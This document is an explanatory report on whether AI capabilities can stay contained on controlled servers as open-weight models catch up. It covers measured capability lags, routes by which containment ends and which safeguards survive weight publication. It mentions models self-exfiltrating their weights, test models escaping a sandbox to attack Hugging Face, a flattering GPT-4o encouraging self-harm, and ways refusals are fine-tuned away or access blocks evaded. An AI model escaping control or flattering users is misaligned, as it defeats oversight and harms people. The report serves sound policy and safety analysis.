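# Whether AI can stay contained on controlled servers as open-weight models improve, and what compute governance would need to do

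## What does it mean to contain an AI on controlled servers?

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI model, and the machines that run it, where an accountable operator can monitor, limit and stop its use. The companies with the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly work this way. Their customers send requests over the internet and get answers, but can't download the model. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run. These models have improved fast enough to raise the question of how much longer keeping the strongest models on company servers will keep AI's most dangerous capabilities from the public.

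### Weights, and who holds them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the output is right more often. Inference means running the finished model to get output, which doesn't change the weights.

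Most of the cost of making a model comes before it has any customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights avoids that cost. They still need suitable hardware, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but they don't need the developer's data, staff or permission.

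Picturing "controlled servers" as one guarded building is roughly right for training but misleading for inference. According to *CloakLM* (2026), training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while inference has to spread over rented accelerators (the specialised chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic), shared data centres and several regions. A popular closed model therefore exists in many copies, some of them on machines that belong to another company, but one operator controls them all.

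Developers can give people different levels of access to a model. A company may keep it entirely to itself, offer it through a chat application, or sell access through an API, which lets other people's programs send it requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a bit further on their own examples, without handing over the result. All of these are closed models. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code.) The distinction that matters for containment is between renting access to a model and downloading it. Once people can download a model, they can copy, alter and pass it on beyond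 the original developer's sight or influence, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

### What the operator of a hosted model can do

An operator can control how a hosted model is used because every request passes through machines the operator runs. It can log requests and check them for signs of misuse. It can require customers to identify themselves, limit how many requests an account makes per hour, and close accounts. It can also filter inputs and outputs, and if someone finds a way around the filters, the operator can fix the flaw once for all users.

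A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released later that year. It could stop offering the download, but the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

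Running a model on controlled servers doesn't make it safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, one public effort collected more than 60,000 attacks that got leading models to break their own companies' rules. Hosting does give the operator a chance to notice a failure and respond. In exchange, users give up some privacy and independence, since the provider can read what they send and may change or retire a model they rely on. Keeping that privacy and independence is among the ordinary, legitimate reasons people want open weights.

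### The older idea of a box

Before large language models, people who wrote about containment mostly imagined an AI cut off from the internet. In the version that software engineer Sean Goedecke retells in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, a lone genius builds the AI on an offline laptop, and it can escape only by persuading its maker to let it out. This was the "boxing problem", and the worry was that a clever enough AI would always succeed.

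In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used a game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and the two typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. He offered the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in. Both gatekeepers let it out. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky has called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems fair for two games among people interested in the subject. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) still treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. It focuses mainly on systems being tested in a laboratory, where staff could physically unplug them from the internet.

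Hardly any of this describes a commercial model in 2026. Its owner deliberately connects it to the internet and sells access to millions of people, many of whom willingly let it use their email and code. But it is far too big to escape onto a laptop. Goedecke guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty top-end GPUs to run at all.

Developers still build sandboxes, which are closed test environments that limit what an AI agent can access. A sandbox can fail even while the model's weights stay in place. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models under test attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. The operator can still switch off an agent that escapes its sandbox this way, provided the operator notices.

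### What containment rests on

Containment in the modern sense depends on the weights staying secret, the operator being willing and able to act, and no comparable model being available elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. This is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a competent thief would not announce the theft and the victim might not want to disclose it. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from such attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

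An operator's willingness to withdraw a model depends partly on commercial concerns, because doing so costs money and annoys customers. Its ability to cut off access is less obvious, because an operator can control the servers and still not know which users to block. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes how Chinese developers accessed American models through a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", which conceal where requests come from. When a provider blocked one path, the traffic moved automatically to another.

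Unlike the other conditions, the last one is outside the operator's control. Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, monitors every account and acts on everything it sees, another developer can still put an equivalent model on the internet.

Something close to that happened in 2026, at least for hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave open and closed models 70 short hacking exercises, with five attempts at each. A technically minded novice could do the easiest, while the hardest would normally take a specialist with ten or more years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at every level of difficulty. This didn't require anyone to steal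 Opus 4.6. Anthropic could still ban anyone who misused its model, but they could then download GLM-5.2 instead.

That example covers only short exercises. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 did no better than an older Claude model, and AISI puts the overall gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is stronger than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking. But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and its American counterpart tested it on turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Asking whether "a comparable model" exists therefore requires specifying the task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute this way, so a model may be able to replace another for finding vulnerabilities but not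 for carrying out a break-in unaided.

### Three things one might want to contain

Opus 4.6 is contained as a particular model, because its weights are on machines that Anthropic controls and Anthropic can in principle account for every copy. Its level of ability at short hacking exercises has not been contained since June 2026. When people argue about whether containment "has failed", some often mean the model while others mean the capability.

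A developer is responsible for confining its own model, but no single developer can keep a level of capability out of general reach, because any other developer that reaches that level could publish its model's weights. For most kinds of misuse, the capability matters more than which model provides it. A criminal who wants working malware, for example, could use any model able to write it.

There is also the number of copies running uncontrolled, which, unlike the other two, is a matter of degree. After a release there may be ten copies or ten million, and the difference affects how much harm they can do and how hard they would be to deal with. It is also the quantity people know least about. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of running copies, because one may sit unused on a disk while another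 serves thousands of people from a rented data centre.

A developer or hosting site still has some influence after a model's weights are released. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down a download can slow a model's spread but cannot undo the release. Hardware is the larger limit on the number of copies.

A post-containment regime is one in which models of a given capability run widely on machines where no accountable operator can stop them. A single stolen copy held by an intelligence agency could be harmful, but it would not amount to such a regime. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes such a regime, in which individuals and organisations build powerful systems "in the wild" on top of open models, far from the laboratories where most safety work happens.

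Containment is always relative to a particular capability. DeepSeek's R1 equalled OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks in January 2025 and has been free to download ever since, so reasoning at that level has been uncontained for almost two years. It is still unclear whether the same will happen with much more dangerous capabilities.

### Four ways it can end

Containment of a capability can end by any of four routes:

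- Publication: a developer that has the capability releases the weights for anyone to download.
- Theft: an outsider or an employee copies the weights from the developer's machines without authority.
- Self-exfiltration: a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control without permission.
- Independent training: another developer builds an equivalent model from its own data and computation, perhaps with the help of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

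These routes can combine. Theft or independent training may give the capability to only one more careful owner. It spreads further when that owner publishes the model or has it stolen. Kimi K3 is an example of two routes combining. NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot trained it using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot then released it as an open-weight model. This did not require Claude Fable 5's own weights to leave Anthropic.

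Commey considers several routes together by giving each a rate, meaning its chance per year of delivering an adequate substitute to some group of people. If the routes are independent and the rates constant, the rates add up, and the expected wait is one divided by their sum. With invented rates of 0.8 a year for open publication of an equivalent and 0.1 for theft, the expected wait is 1/0.9 years, or a little over 13 months. Perfect security against theft would extend it by less than two months, to 1/0.8 years, or 15 months.

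The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a leaked model would also help anyone training a rival. Even so, closing a minor route does little while a major one stays open. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, well-equipped adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait 1.43.

Since no developer can stop another from training or publishing an equivalent model, some of the hope for control has moved to compute governance, which means steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and computation it needs. Chips seem easier to control than files because they are expensive physical goods that large AI projects must order by the thousand, as the researcher Lennart Heim observes in 80,000 Hours' *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on distributing files work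 poorly because people can copy them so easily.

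## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

In 2026, the best open-weight models have performed about as well as the best closed models from three to ten months earlier. Estimates vary because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The delay, called the capability lag, largely determines how long a dangerous ability stays confined to company servers when another developer is willing to publish an open-weight model with the same ability.

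### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first matched the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The scores come from the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a single estimate of general ability that the testing company fits to results from its many evaluations.

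The lag depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. It will keep growing by a day each day until somebody releases a stronger open model, and then it will drop. Raschka also gives launch-day lags for earlier models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Launch-day figures make open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are, because the lag is lowest on the day of release.

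Comparing models released years apart takes some statistics. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). By then the best models get nearly everything right, and the test no longer separates them. One way around this comes from school examinations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a government body that tests models, treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

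p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task exactly as difficult as the model is able. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together. It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's evaluation of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Those 460 points multiply the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

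Scores like these have margins of error, and how those margins are treated can change the lag by months. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of its data, and treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag under this fairly lenient rule was four months. With the same models and data, the lag rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher.

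The gap averaged eight points on this index. Epoch AI roughly estimates that when the index launched, five points corresponded to one doubling of the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, an eight-point gap would mean that the best closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

### Looking back and looking forward

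Raschka's 93 days is how far back one must go to find a closed model at the open model's level. It doesn't imply that today's best closed model will have a downloadable equivalent three months after its release. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open model had come near that, so the time open models will take to get from 337 to 368 is still unknown.

The two numbers would agree if closed models improved smoothly and open models followed at a constant distance, but closed models sometimes improve in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. When AISI published its estimate of the open models' lag that summer, it warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match those jumps.

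### The lag in hacking ability

AISI's estimate rests on two kinds of test. One is the set of 70 short exercises on which GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. Another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched one released five months earlier. Only eight of the exercises were at expert level, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the most dangerous capabilities.

The other kind is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even when it was new. Together, the two kinds of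 test give AISI's range of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the range had been six to ten months.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan.

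The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help with a step the model manages occasionally, though not with one it can never manage. A lag measured at equal numbers of attempts therefore overstates the closed model's advantage for anyone on a budget.

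Kimi K3 came out in July, too late for that study. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it got further into the same network than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 on average against step 11. The strongest American models averaged step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. On the Chrome exercises, it never achieved the most serious result, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models averaged 20 successes out of 41.

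In August Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3 and published the weights soon afterwards. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open models on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The release also gave a first answer to the question AISI had left open. Anthropic's staff regard GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say such models arrived about five months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in how people see open ones, and "similarly capable" is a looser standard than an equal score. Still, projecting AISI's range forward in July would have given roughly the right answer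 this time.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends most on whether the tests are public or private, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

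Two coding tests account for part of this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. Two months later, GLM-5.2 similarly scored 75% on the public test and 42% on the private one, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

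A developer can get this result without cheating, because questions from public tests circulate online and can end up in the training data. Developers also train on tasks that resemble well-known tests, which raises scores on those tests more than it improves ability at other tasks. Closed developers do this too, but open developers seem to do it more. Z.ai has a particular reason to do it, since its benchmark results directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026).

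A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks also found that open models lag further behind closed models on private tests than on public ones. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it, for scores usually spaced five percentage points apart. The lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private tests.

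The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models reach some scores early. Neither problem looks large enough to account for the whole difference of about four months between the two kinds of test.

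| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, hacking tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, public and private tests, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
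| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | First to reach each score | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

The measured gap depends on task length as well as secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model succeeds at 99% of the steps in a task and another at 95%. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but on a 32-step task with no second chances, the first succeeds 72% of the time and the second 19%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the effect is usually milder, but it helps explain why Kimi K3 can look close to the frontier on ordinary coding tests and far from it on a simulated break-in.

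Even among tests of similar length, the choice can change the answer completely. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024. By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 matched it after 130 days. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran a different set of benchmarks and found that open models needed eight and a half months, until an improved R1 came out in May 2025. WeirdML is a set of 19 deliberately unusual machine-learning problems, on which a model can't rely much on having seen something similar. Open models still hadn't caught up with o1 there after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

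Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack.

Private tests and tests of long tasks deserve more weight in judging containment. Someone planning a break-in needs a model that can work through an unfamiliar network for hours, and these tests resemble that work more closely than a test whose questions have been online for a year. They make a lag of six to ten months more believable than one of three. But that lag is an average over many abilities, and open-weight models will have caught up on a few of them much sooner.

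### What moves the lag

Closed companies' greater spending on computation should give them a long lead, because it lets them train larger models and run more experiments. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese open-weight developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Developers need less computation to follow the leading models than to build them first. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, though it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh as many, and the model came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and Moonshot could see from the closed models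 which approaches were worth copying. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, and the others work out what it did and repeat it.

People disagree about how much of this copying is distillation. The American security agencies' account of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 makes distillation sound important, but Interconnects doubts that it is the main factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. That requires practice tasks and the infrastructure to run them at scale, neither of which a developer can get just by recording another model's answers. A developer may be able to buy the tasks, though, since Interconnects reports that American data companies are selling to Chinese developers.

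These accounts concern different models, so both could be right. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's failure on the hardest Chrome exercises. That would make sense if a distilled model fails to learn what its teacher rarely does or refuses to do. Nobody knows how much blocking distillation would lengthen the lag.

Interconnects considers release timing the largest factor. Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, partly for safety testing. Z.ai can spend those months improving its own model. The lag between public releases can therefore shrink because closed labs release more slowly, even if what each side can build hasn't changed.

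Closed developers' delays between training and release are long enough to affect the measured lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. Raschka's lag of 177 days for Ergo counts from that release, and counting from the assumed end of training would raise it to 291 days. Amazon presumably also finished Ergo some time before publishing it, so the true difference between the companies is probably smaller. Cloutier and colleagues use the same figures to argue against the popular view that release delays explain the shorter lags of 2026, because closed developers were already holding models back for months in 2023.

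A count like Raschka's, which includes only publicly available closed models, omits restricted releases. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected security organisations in April. If companies keep their strongest models internal for longer, public comparisons could show the lag shrinking to nothing while the private lead grows. Epoch says its four-month estimate probably understates the gap, both because of unreleased models and because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

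If open-weight models lag only slightly behind publicly available closed models, people will soon be able to download the abilities they can already rent. A short lag is much weaker evidence about when the most dangerous abilities will become downloadable, if these exist only in models that nobody outside the company that built them can use.

### Is the lag closing?

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from AISI, which used the same kinds of test in both years and found that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Cloutier and colleagues go further, claiming that catch-up time has halved with each era of language models. But they cover only three eras, and the result for the third depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. An open model took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests. Six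 months is well over half of the previous era's 8.5 months. They also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and describes its calculation as simplified, but the larger problem is the assumption that the rates will continue.

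A similar projection has already failed. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another of the company's indexes. Dborin had never taken the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months.

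Other evidence points to a steady or growing lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Measured in points, the gap rose from about seven to eight, a change within the margin of error. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. Epoch's October estimate of the lag in hacking, six to seven months, is at the upper end of AISI's July range, but the methods differ too much to show that the lag widened over the summer.

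The measurements suggest that open-weight models' lag behind closed models has held roughly steady since early 2025, though it narrowed somewhat in hacking during the first half of 2026. They don't support a forecast of parity, and they don't suggest that closed developers are pulling away for good, at least with the models they release. The difference in ability can still widen while the lag in months stays the same, because a four-month lag represents more progress when closed models are improving faster.

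## What control is lost when a model's weights are published?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up every safeguard that depends on the developer running the model. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and anyone who has the weights can change those with further training. An open-weight model is therefore easier to misuse than a closed model with the same score on a hacking test.

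### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | What happens to it after publication |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Ends on private machines. A company that hosts the model can still watch its own customers. |
| Input and output filters | The developer can offer them with the model, but users can leave them off. |
| Account bans | End, because nobody needs an account to run a downloaded copy. |
| Patches | The developer can publish a corrected version, but older copies keep the flaw. |
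| Withdrawal | Stops downloads from the official page. Existing copies still work. |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the weights until someone trains them away. |

Trained refusals are part of the weights because they come from teaching a model to decline harmful requests. Everything else in the table is a program or procedure around the model. Some of these still help in some cases after the weights are published. A hosting company can ban an abusive customer, although the customer can move to another host or rent a machine. AISI thinks filters are worth releasing alongside open models because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into their products.

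Patches work less well for open-weight models than for hosted services because a fix reaches only the users who choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. If many applications use the same open model, they may all share a flaw long after the developer has corrected it. The safety group Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, so it includes the view of a developer that publishes its weights.

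Developers also try to keep some control by contract. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists licences that forbid certain uses, and notes that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. Courts have hardly tested such terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence may restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to stop an anonymous person from misusing a model on a private machine.

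### How much refusals do in practice

Recent open models rarely refuse hacking tasks, so users have few refusals to remove. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the models' safeguards barely slowed the testers, although DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused an exercise, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code). Kimi K3 helped the testers develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder.

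The American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their system-level safeguards off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is the right way to measure the capability lag, but the public versions have safeguards on, which would hinder an ordinary attacker. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to that attacker despite its lower scores.

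Weaker safeguards matter only if the model is capable of helping with harmful tasks. AISI also tested 14 models on long fraud and cybercrime tasks. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the models gave little practical assistance, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But users without the skill can download a model that a capable team has altered and published. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that training on common, harmless datasets has this effect, so a company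 adapting a model to its own business may make it less safe without noticing.

### No way to recall a copy

A developer can postpone publishing a model's weights, but it can't undo publication. This matters most when the harm becomes clear only after release. Modified versions of open image generators are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and the original developers can't retrieve the copies in use.

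The usual way to judge a release is to ask how much risk it adds to what people can already download. But because published weights can't be recalled, each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of individually acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk, even though each may add only a little.

### Abilities that appear after release

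A safety test before release shows what the testers could get a model to do with the methods they had, but someone may later find a better method. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), in July 2024. Two months later, OpenAI's o1-preview showed how much models improve when they reason at length before answering. Cheap methods for adding this ability appeared the following year, so nobody testing Llama in July 2024 could have used them.

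In one such recipe, *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 examples, selected 1,000 and fine-tuned a model on them. A later version, s1.1, replaced the worked reasoning in those examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). R1 didn't exist when Meta released Llama 3.1.

The s1.1 models started from Alibaba's Qwen, so they don't prove that 1,000 examples would be enough for Llama 405B. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) is more direct evidence. Nvidia cut Llama 3.1 405B down to 253 billion parameters and trained it to reason, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. The resulting model outperformed R1 and ran on a single machine with eight GPUs. This took much more work than s1, and it is hard to say how much of the final ability came from Llama and how much from Nvidia's training. That hardly matters for containment, because Meta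 had no control over what Nvidia did with the weights either way.

Casper and colleagues call such hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models. Better tools can also expose it, since a model that fails at a long task by itself may succeed with search and software that tracks its progress.

The result of a pre-release test can therefore go out of date. If a new method makes a hosted model more dangerous, the developer can rerun the tests and restrict access. The developer of an open model can also rerun them, but can do little about a bad result except warn people. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend testing an open model for the most that a well-resourced team could extract by fine-tuning it, and setting the threshold for dangerous capability lower than for a hosted model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight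 model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying malicious fine-tuning before release. Even that kind of test can't include methods nobody has invented yet, and there is no good way to calculate how much margin to leave for them.

So far, newer open models have made late discoveries less important. Anyone who wanted an open reasoning model in early 2025 could download R1, so an upgraded Llama added little to what the public could do. Late discoveries would matter more if developers stopped publishing their strongest models. People would then have a reason to keep improving the last ones available, and what the public could do with them would keep growing after the releases ended.

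### Safeguards meant to last

Researchers have tried two main ways to build safeguards that survive publication. They can train a finished model so that its safeguards resist further training, or they can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

Resistant training hasn't held up well. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, meaning further training intended to restore a harmful ability. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. (Each step changes the weights slightly in response to a small batch of examples.) *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure. The methods probably fail because training a finished model mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so a little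 more training brings it back.

Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a keyword list to flag documents containing two or more terms connected with biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

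The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added at the end of training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't weaken the filtered models either.

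A safeguard ten times better than a weak one may still be weak. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 in computing costs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands, and think the main obstacle may be getting the data. The relatively harmless dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. Dangerous data should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

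Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a relevant scientific abstract. A second defence, which disrupts how the model processes harmful material, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information used together.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. An attacker also needed about 13 times as much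 text to undo the token filtering as to undo a leading method applied after training.

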